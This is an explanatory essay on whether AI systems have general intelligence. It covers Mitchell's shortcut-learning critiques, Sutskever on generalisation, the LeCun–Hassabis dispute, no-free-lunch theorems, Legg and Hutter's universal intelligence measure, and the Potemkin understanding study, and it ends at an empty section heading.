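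Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the photographed lesions are malignant, and that a ruler appears beside 80% of the malignant ones and 20% of the benign ones. A program that answers "malignant" only when it detects a ruler will be right 80% of the time without examining any skin. It will do equally well on new photographs from the same source, so an ordinary test won't reveal the problem. In a clinic that places a ruler beside every lesion, the program will call all of them malignant and be right only half the time. The real network relied only partly on rulers, so its failure would be less extreme.

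Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who argued that predicting text requires understanding the world, agrees that models are jagged. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. He describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when he points that out, it brings back the first.

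Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career and thinks models resemble the first. He also suspects that companies design some training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would raise scores more than it improves performance on ordinary work.

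His criticism is striking because he thinks LLMs learn a great deal about the world. In a 2023 interview that The Yale Review quotes, he said that a network trained to predict text learns about people's "hopes, dreams, and motivations". If he is right on both points, a model can have a world model and still generalise worse than a person does. Poor generalisation therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a world model, though some of Mitchell's arguments might suggest that it does.

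Sutskever now runs a company looking for new training methods, so he has a commercial reason to stress the limits of existing ones. He also expects someone to close the gap, since human brains show that better generalisation is possible.

### Learning by acting and caring

Mitchell traces jaggedness partly to how LLMs learn. The Yale Review essay contrasts these "passive predictors of next tokens" with people, who are curious, intervene in the world and care about the consequences of their actions.

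Acting can separate causes from things that merely occur together. A network that only receives photographs learns to associate rulers with malignant lesions, but someone who could take the ruler away would see that the lesion stayed the same. However, developers now give models some experience of acting. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message has acted and observed the result, so only the first stage of its training is passive.

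In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, an interview by Riley (2026), Mitchell says that she is "agnostic" about whether a machine needs a body but thinks that a body makes learning more efficient. She also says that LLMs do not yet have the kind of world models that people use to deal with novelty.

Sutskever offers some support for the idea that caring matters. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and seemed fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions act as a "value function", a running sense of how well things are going, which lets a learner correct a mistake before seeing the final result. A teenager learning to drive can tell at once that a turn went badly and needs only about ten hours of practice.

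One anecdote about a patient is weak evidence, and engineers might build a value function without emotions. Evolution may also explain much of the teenager's advantage, because good vision and coordination helped our ancestors survive. Sutskever points out that evolution can hardly have prepared people specifically for mathematics or programming, so he takes our ability to learn them as a sign that people have a better general way of learning.

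### Clever Hans and control experiments

To find out whether a machine understands something, Mitchell recommends the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, which can't explain their thinking either. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her lecture at a large AI conference in 2025, starts with the case of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. Asked for 14 plus 12, he would tap his hoof 26 times. He also seemed able to read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music.

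Observers first suspected that Hans's trainer was signalling the answers, but the horse could perform when the trainer was away. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then considered another explanation, that Hans was responding to whoever asked the question. Pfungst changed the conditions so that the two explanations predicted different results.

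| Condition | If Hans calculates | If Hans reads the questioner's face | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questioner knows the answer and Hans can see their face | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The questioner does not know the answer | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hans cannot see the questioner's face | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

Hans stopped tapping when he saw the slight, unintentional change in a questioner's expression as he reached the right number. He could read this signal on Pfungst's face even when Pfungst tried to suppress it.

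Under the ordinary conditions, no number of correct answers from Hans could show which of the two explanations was right. Both made a correct answer about equally likely, so the odds in the previous section's formula stayed the same. A control experiment tests for an ability under conditions where success would be unlikely without it.

The same approach works with AI. Mitchell recalls in Quanta Magazine that one system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers removed the diagrams, the system could still do the task, because the wording of the questions was associated with the correct answers. In her own group's experiment, leading models and human volunteers solved puzzles about patterns in coloured grids and stated the rule they had used. When people produced the correct grid, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for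 the models. Accuracy alone would therefore have exaggerated how often the models found the intended concept, although they usually did.

Researchers also need to test simpler explanations for a result. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced when it reached the top, and found that babies chose whichever puppet appeared in the episode with bouncing. The lead researcher on the first study replied in 2015 that the second group's puppets may not have seemed to be trying to climb. In 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes such exchanges as common in psychology but rare in AI, where researchers often report a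 score and move on.

### Different understanding or none

Odd errors may show that a machine thinks differently from people without showing that it understands nothing. Many people see two equal lines as unequal in an optical illusion, even after measuring them, but we don't conclude that they fail to understand length. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves suggest that AI may have produced "new modes of understanding". They also ask whether a model's associations should still be called "shortcuts" if those associations gave it abilities equivalent to human understanding.

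Whether an error shows a lack of understanding depends on how well the model can still do the task when testers remove the shortcut. BERT could barely do it at all. But in Mitchell's grid experiment, models working from images sometimes produced the intended rule and got the size of the grid wrong, so their wrong answers hid some understanding. Even if a machine understands things in its own way, Mitchell's warning about scores still applies, because a score may be a much weaker guide to what else the machine can do than it would be for a person.

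### Failures that newer models have overcome

Much of Mitchell's evidence is old by the standards of the field. BERT and the skin-lesion network date from the late 2010s. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) describes giving ChatGPT a reworded version of an exam question on which it had earned an A+ and getting an incoherent answer. She also reports that GPT-4 failed a variant of a physical-reasoning test. Neither result is much evidence about the models of late 2026. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, only three years after saying they were good at grade-school mathematics.

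Mitchell has acknowledged some of this progress. In July 2026, when asked about the AI result on Erdős's problem about distances between points, she said that successfully combining two unexpected ideas was creative. The result also reminded her of EURISKO, an early program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas, leaving a person to find the few interesting results among hundreds. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new model had taken and how it recognised the right one.

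The comparison with EURISKO became less convincing in October, when OpenAI released the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because finding such a long proof requires some way of telling which steps are promising. Open problems also meet one of Pfungst's conditions, that the questioner does not know the answer. Hans failed under that condition and the models succeeded, so unintended hints from a questioner cannot explain their proofs.

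Mathematicians still disagree about what it means to understand a proof. Mitchell's institute, the Santa Fe Institute, held a working group on this question and describes it in *Proofs and reasons*. Simon DeDeo, who co-organised the group, considers the question more important now that machines prove theorems that were once at the "absolute outer edge of human possibility".

Success in mathematics also doesn't show how well these models apply ordinary concepts in other areas, where answers often can't be checked mechanically. Mitchell complains that people dismiss careful negative results because AI is "improving so fast". A new model may not share an old model's failure, but a higher score doesn't show that the failure is gone. Finding out requires repeating the control experiment on the new model.

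## The case that no intelligence is general

Chen and colleagues think some machines now share people's general intelligence, and Mitchell doubts it. Yann LeCun thinks both sides are wrong to assume that people have general intelligence. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs the company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

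Late in 2025, LeCun said on The Information Bottleneck, a podcast by the researchers Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush, that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". In February 2026, he and Shwartz-Ziv published a full version of the argument with Goldfeder and Wyder in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

### People as specialists

LeCun holds that evolution gave people the abilities that helped them survive, and that we mistake these for general intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by James Manyika of Google, he points out that a $30 gadget can beat us at chess. People once made careers of calculating tables of logarithms, and science fiction writers imagined testing a robot's intelligence by having it solve an integral. Computers now do both easily. Chess is hard for us, he said on the podcast, because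 we have to search a branching tree of moves and replies, and our memories are too small to hold much of it.

Goldfeder and colleagues consider two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan ahead, walk around and recognise objects. The other is that people can train for almost any job, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that both reasons are circular, because they define generality by what people do and then conclude that people are general. Lists of such abilities rarely include echolocation, for example, which some animals use to find their way.

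They add that we cannot perceive our own blind spots. If so, feeling able to learn anything is poor evidence that we can. But the argument isn't evidence that there are things we can't learn. People also discover some of their blind spots. For example, we know that bats use echoes in a way we can't, and we have built sonar to make up for it.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. A program that plays much better than he does is not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards and that people in general are bad at it.

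The example shows that the best human performance can be far below what is possible, but not that human abilities are narrow. Carlsen loses to chess programs, but he can also hold a conversation and find his way home, which they can't do. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the example concerns depth, and they don't require more depth than people have. Calling a player good also requires some kind of comparison. Chess programs get their ratings from games against other players, so by the same reasoning no program is objectively good at chess either.

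### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

LeCun also makes a mathematical argument that there can never be a completely general intelligence. He bases it on the "no free lunch" theorems, results about learning that David Wolpert made famous in the 1990s.

Suppose three switches control a lamp. Each switch can be up or down, so there are 2³ = 8 settings. The lamp can be on or off in each setting, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for when it is on. A learner tries six settings and finds that the lamp is on whenever the first switch is up and off whenever it is down. The learner now has to predict whether the lamp is on in the last two settings, A (first switch up) and B (first switch down). Four of the 256 rules fit what it has seen.

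One learner expects the pattern to continue, so it predicts that the lamp will be on in A and off in B. A contrary learner predicts the opposite.

| Lamp in setting A | Lamp in setting B | Score of the learner that follows the pattern | Score of the contrary learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 100% | 0% |
| On | On | 50% | 50% |
| Off | Off | 50% | 50% |
| Off | On | 0% | 100% |
| **Average** | | **50%** | **50%** |

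Both learners do no better on average than a coin toss. This is true whatever a learner saw in the first six settings and however it guesses, so its average over all 256 rules is also 50%. The result holds for any number of switches. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all yes-or-no problems.

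A learner can therefore beat chance only if it has an inductive bias that suits the problems it meets. An inductive bias is something apart from the data that leads the learner to prefer one conclusion over another. No learner can do well at every possible problem, so if "general" means doing that, LeCun is right that no intelligence is general.

However, the average gives all 256 rules equal weight, as if someone had wired the lamp by tossing a coin for each setting. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, on this assumption, the settings a learner has seen provide no evidence about the others. With real lamps, and most other things people or machines learn about, the cases already seen do provide evidence about the rest.

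Goldblum and colleagues make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. Most strings of random digits can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of binary strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, so no more than one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. But real datasets usually compress well, which makes them extremely unusual among all possible datasets.

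Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed to recognise pictures. The images had no meaningful spatial structure, but the networks still learned patterns that carried over to new cases. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple sequences of numbers over complex ones, and so did untrained language models with random parameters. A preference for simplicity seems to suit many unrelated problems, so one kind of learner can do well at many of them.

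These experiments show what one kind of network can learn when researchers train it separately on each problem. They don't show that a single trained system can do everything at once, which is what Goldfeder and colleagues doubt. They argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But a system needn't learn every task separately. Learning arithmetic, for example, helps with both accounting and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but point out that training on one task can also make a network worse at another. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the network, and can't be worked out from the theorem.

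### A score over all computable environments

The most ambitious attempt to define a fully general intelligence is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their formula gives any agent a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be a person, a program or anything else that receives observations and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
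- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
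- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its weighted rewards.

One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, so that the total cannot exceed 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses "one" is right half the time, so its V is 0.5, while an agent that always guesses "two" has a V of 0.25. If the shortest program for the game were 20 bits long, the game's weight would be about one in a million, and it would add about 0.0000005 to the better agent's score.

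Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so people already score higher on them by using Occam's razor. The weighting is also Legg and Hutter's answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies only if all possibilities have equal weight.

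Deep Blue has a very low score on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one would score higher. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score far above some learning programs, because much of the brain processes signals from the human senses and is "quite specialised". AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

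No computer can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, including those still running. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that there is no general method for telling whether a program will ever stop. AIXI relies on the same quantity, so no computer can run it either. Practical tests have to use a sample of environments and a substitute for K, as Legg and Veness (2011) attempted in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

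The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. If a language had a single short command for chess, chess would get more weight and Deep Blue's score would rise. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple languages. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. Even a definition of general intelligence this abstract therefore requires a choice about which problems matter most.

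### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problems it learns from. But he argued that human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation any other computer can. He concluded that brains and these models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

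Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, which they consider far from obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

Being able to do something in theory is little evidence of intelligence. A cheap home computer from the 1980s would be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. In theory, a person with enough paper could follow the steps of a program that searches every possible game of chess. But the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ such games, and a human life lasts about three billion seconds, so the person could never finish. Following the steps also wouldn't amount to learning chess.

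Counting all possible problems isn't a good measure of human intelligence either. With 300 switches instead of three, a rule for the lamp must cover 2³⁰⁰ settings, so most such rules, like Block's table of conversations, would be too large for any physical system to store. A person, a thermostat and any future superintelligence could each handle only a minuscule share of the possible rules, so the count can't show that people are narrow compared with anything else.

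Hassabis has better evidence in human achievements. He finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun could answer that people invent games that suit human minds, so chess is a poor test of how far our abilities reach. That objection doesn't apply to the orbits of the planets, which people worked out even though they weren't designed to suit us. Even if human intelligence is a set of abilities that evolved for survival, some of them work on problems very different from the ones they evolved to solve. Human intelligence is therefore general to a considerable degree, though not universal.

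### Adaptability as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to stop aiming for AGI. They think a goal for the field should be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they argue that each popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these criteria. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no finite system could do well in as many environments as it requires. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task people can. Goldfeder and colleagues call this inconsistent because human abilities are not general. They object to OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks.

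The objection to Legg and Hutter is not quite right, because their formula measures intelligence by degree, and a system can score higher than another without doing well in every environment.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. A system would have this kind of intelligence if it could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, which also concerns learning, but they don't want to call such a system general or use people as the benchmark.

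The proposal keeps most of the breadth its proponents object to. Whatever its name, most people would consider a system AGI if it could learn to outperform humans at every task they do.

Measuring speed still leaves the problem of choosing tasks. Suppose one system needs 1 hour to learn a language and 19 to learn to drive, while another needs 9 hours for each. If the two tasks count equally, the second system is faster, averaging 9 hours against 10. If languages count three times as much as driving, the first system is faster, because its average falls to 5.5 hours. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks beyond human ability to those with "utility", a word they leave undefined. They say their argument doesn't depend on it, but the measurement does, so their definition doesn't yet meet their own third requirement.

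Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument for building specialists. DeepMind's AlphaFold made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its design focused on that problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would do as well, unless it contained specialised parts. Some large models already have such parts and send each input through only a few of them. But a system made of specialists can still be general in what it does, as a hospital can treat most illnesses although each doctor treats only a few.

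### Strange intelligence

The choice of weights also makes it hard to rank minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the philosophers who deny that minds fit on a single scale, say that building one would require dividing all cognitive work into types, deciding how much each type matters and combining the results. They argue that for every such model, another is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two systems, as it did for the two that were learning a language and learning to drive.

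Some comparisons remain valid despite this argument. A system that is better than another at every task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, and we can say that a person has broader abilities than a pocket calculator without scoring either. A single score would also lose little information if different abilities were strongly correlated, and whether they are is a statistical question.

The choice of environment matters as much as the choice of task. People can achieve very few of their goals in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust. A dolphin would be unfair to judge us by how we cope in its surroundings, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we risk judging machines just as unfairly. They also ask why the standard for AGI isn't apes, which presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling.

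They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. AI is likely to be strange because its structure and history differ from ours, which would help explain why its abilities are jagged.

Image classifiers show how this can happen. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2015 that such classifiers had not learned the true concepts behind the labels. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the classifiers were reasoning in an alien way, and that their mistakes do not show a complete lack of understanding. The experiment supports the claim about alien reasoning better than the claim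 about understanding. A classifier that diagnoses skin cancer from a ruler beside the lesion is also responding to a real feature of the photograph, but the ruler is not a sound basis for diagnosis.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about strange intelligence, Chen and colleagues cannot infer broad ability from an olympiad medal. But they can still argue that current systems have general intelligence, because on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account it comes in degrees and increases with the range of goals and environments in which a system succeeds.

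Mitchell's examples of strange failures are also less convincing, because some of them may only be blind spots that differ from ours. But a model that fails at most variations of a simple problem probably cannot solve that kind of problem. Her warning about benchmark scores still holds, because we rely on familiar patterns of ability to guess what else a test-taker can do.

### How much of the dispute is about words

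Whether people have general intelligence depends on which meaning one chooses.

| Meaning of "general" | Do people qualify? |
|---|---|
| Good at every possible problem | No, and nothing else could |
| Able in theory to compute anything, with unlimited time and memory | Probably, but so would a simple computer |
| Able to do or learn a wide range of the tasks people care about | Yes |

LeCun and Hassabis could agree on all three answers. In his interview with Manyika, LeCun calls the matter "a question of vocabulary" and says he objects only to the word "general". He has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. LeCun and Hassabis also agreed in January 2026 that AI systems at the time fell short of human intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis called them "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

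The argument over whether people are general is therefore mostly about words. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that words matter when they define a whole field's goal, because researchers who think of people as general may try to imitate them instead of building machines that can do what people can't. That is a good reason to be careful about goals, but it adds no evidence about how broad human abilities are.

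Even if everyone used the same words, they would still disagree about how to build such machines. LeCun thinks LLMs are the wrong route. In November 2026 he compared the data they learn from with what a child sees, according to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Nearly all publicly available text comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, or up to 90 terabytes at about three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

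The calculation is weaker than it looks. What we see changes little from one moment to the next, so much of the child's data is repetition, and LeCun himself argues that an intelligent system must discard most sensory detail. People who are blind from birth receive far less data but are no less intelligent. LeCun's concern about what text leaves out is more serious, because writers rarely describe how ordinary objects move or what happens when someone pushes them. But developers now also train models on images and let them act and see the results, so a limit on learning from text would not necessarily limit these models.

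Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that LLMs become unreliable in long tasks because their errors build up. LeCun has expressed this as a formula, where *e* is the chance of a fatal error in each token and *n* is the number of tokens:

probability that the whole answer is correct = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a model got one token in a thousand wrong, a 10,000-token answer would be correct less than once in 20,000 attempts. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs them. But reasoning models can correct their mistakes, and the long proofs of 2026 show that errors need not build up as the formula predicts, at least in mathematics. LeCun's doubts are harder to dismiss for work in the physical world, where a mistake may become obvious only when it is too late to correct.

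## Whether tests made for people work on machines

Many benchmarks reuse exams written for people, such as medical licensing exams and mathematics competitions. An exam covers only a tiny part of its subject, but examiners can still draw conclusions from it because they know how students usually go wrong. If AI is as strange as Chilson and Schwitzgebel think, machines may make different mistakes, and we may learn much less about them from the same exam.

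### Why a short exam works for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this argument precise. They treat a concept as a rule for sorting cases, and they represent someone's interpretation of it as a function f. Given a possible definition or example, f returns 1 if that person or machine would accept it and 0 if not. In slightly simplified notation:

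- c is the correct interpretation.
- H is the set of interpretations that people actually have, including mistaken ones.
- L is the set of interpretations that LLMs can have.
- A keystone is a smallest set of questions that nobody in H can answer correctly without having interpretation c.

Keystones exist because people misunderstand concepts in a few systematic ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question reveals the mistake.

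Leap years are a simple example. Every fourth year is a leap year, except century years not divisible by 400. Suppose people misunderstand this rule in only two ways, and a machine misunderstands it in a third way.

| Interpretation | Is 1900 a leap year? | Is 2000? | Is 2100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | No | Yes | No |
| Human mistake: every fourth year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human mistake: every fourth year except century years | No | No | No |
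| Machine's mistake: every fourth year except 1900 | No | Yes | Yes |

An exam that asks only whether 1900 and 2000 were leap years is enough to test people's understanding of the rule, because each mistake people make about it gives the wrong answer for one of those years. A machine could pass the same exam and still call 2100 a leap year. Adding 2100 to the exam would catch that machine, but not one that got 2100 right and 2200 wrong. No fixed exam can catch every misunderstanding unless something limits the mistakes a machine can make.

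Mancoridis and colleagues say that an LLM has potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone without having the correct interpretation:

f(x) = c(x) for every question x in the keystone, but f ≠ c

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" considers a model that passes an exam on a concept but still misunderstands the concept. Each case the model gets wrong is called a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, whose façades had nothing behind them. The paper concludes that exams made for people are valid tests of LLMs if LLMs can misunderstand a concept in the same ways people can. This condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam would also be valid if every misunderstanding an LLM could have led it to answer at least one question wrong.

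A high score is still informative even if an LLM has potemkin understanding. A model that answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly should do about as well on another sample from the same source. But people usually want to know whether the model can do the other things a student with that score could do, and the score alone doesn't show this.

### Defining a concept and using it

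Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by treating a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right.

The models then had to use the concepts. In the classification task, they judged whether items such as poems from a recent competition or games written by economics students were true examples of a concept. In the generation task, they wrote their own examples under extra conditions. One example had to be about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". In the editing task, they completed or changed an example, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

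| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate counts errors only on concepts that the model had defined correctly. For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that a model answering yes or no at random would have a rate of 1. They did not double the other two rates. The doubled rate makes sense as a measure of distance from guessing, but a reader could easily take the seven models' average of 0.55 to mean that they were wrong more than half the time. One published version of the paper prints 0.44 as the overall rate for classification, but the rates it gives for the seven models average 0.55.

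The best-known example from Mancoridis and colleagues is a short poem. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out". The third line described a lonely cat "sitting", and GPT-4o added "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", the model seemed to recognise that it doesn't. A person who could explain the rhyme scheme might fail to think of a rhyme, but would be very unlikely to offer "soft" as one.

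### Whether models accept their own examples

A model that uses a concept wrongly may misunderstand it consistently, like the person with the 5-8-5 haiku, or it may have conflicting ideas of it. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, each model then judged whether each item it had written was an example of the concept.

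They doubled these rates too. Without the doubling, the models gave inconsistent answers 11% of the time on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and about 31% for Claude 3.5, but no more than 2% for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Reasoning may therefore remove much of the inconsistency. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

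Another test used MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Whenever a model answered a question correctly, it had to write and answer five related questions. It also produced a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. The model then graded all these answers without being told where they came from. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers, but it rejected this answer when grading.

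The models' grades differed from the expected grades 31% of the time, a figure the paper doubles to 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call the doubled rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a disagreement means that the model made a mistake in answering or in grading, and the test misses any mistake made both times. That argument applies only to the 31%, since a doubled lower bound may exceed the true rate. Even the 31% may be too high, because a model might fail to insert the mistake it was asked for and then rightly mark the answer correct, which the test would count as misunderstanding.

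Reasoning models did no better on this test. The rate was 33% for o3-mini and 23% for GPT-4o, so the two automated tests differ on which models understand concepts best.

### How unusual these failures are

Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not measure how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks. The rhyme example is convincing. But students often memorise a definition they can't use, and some of the tasks were hard. One was to construct a game in which, at equilibrium, a player chooses a particular action with a specified probability. Many people who can define an equilibrium would struggle to construct such a game, so it isn't clear how much of the 40% failure rate is peculiar to machines.

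Some of the tasks also tested more than the concept. A model could write a good analogy and still fail because it left out a required word. For the psychological biases, the models had to say whether a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism". A majority of three psychologists decided the right answer, so a model could be marked wrong for giving the same answer as the one who disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about 41% of the time on these posts but only 9% of the time when classifying examples from game theory, where the answers are less open to dispute.

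Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether a correct definition is too weak a test of understanding by also requiring models to classify several examples correctly. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on ten further questions. This is good evidence that the problem goes beyond memorised definitions, though it doesn't show how people would compare.

The formal definition also requires f to equal c everywhere, so a single error counts as a failure to understand. Few people would understand anything by that standard. How frequent and systematic the errors are matters more than whether there are any.

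### Newer models

The models in the study came out in 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole test on the leading models of late 2026. Several related experiments found a gap between how well models state an idea and how well they use it.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on an invented law that made quantities in different areas of physics decay exponentially with time. In a typical failure, a model named the decay correctly and then calculated the answer with ordinary physics. This looks like a potemkin, in which a model explains a concept correctly but fails to apply it. However, it is a harder test than the rhyming one, because the model has to set aside physics that its training text confirmed many times.

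*KLEAR* (2026) controls for knowledge. It uses Korean-language questions at three levels, each demanding more application than the one below. When the questions needed the same knowledge, none of the eight models did better at the top level than at the middle one. When the experimenters gave the models the knowledge they needed, accuracy at the top level ranged from 62.7% for the weakest model to 94.3% for the strongest. The gap between knowing and applying is therefore large in some models and small in others.

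The gap can be much larger in questions about what other people think. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares recognising a mental state with applying that knowledge. For example, a model might have to say whether a shopper knows that a sealed packet is empty, and then whether the shopper will pay for it. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying it. Extra help in the prompt or further training closed part of the gap.

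*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible explanations for the gap: the ability may be missing, the model may have it but not use it unprompted, or the model may represent the relevant facts without connecting them to what it does. Success after a hint favours the second explanation. Similarly, many people know the rules of chess but few can play out several moves in their heads. A model that needs a hint is still unreliable when nobody knows it needs one.

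*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions, and every model accepted 69 of them. Both reasoning models accepted another 78 that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. One of those 78 described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure must be in the main component. A reasoning model supplied the missing detail and accepted the definition, while non-reasoning models read it more literally and noticed the gap. A charitable human reader might also fill in the detail, so this mistake is weak evidence that the reasoning model didn't know the term.

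### Questions the model has already seen

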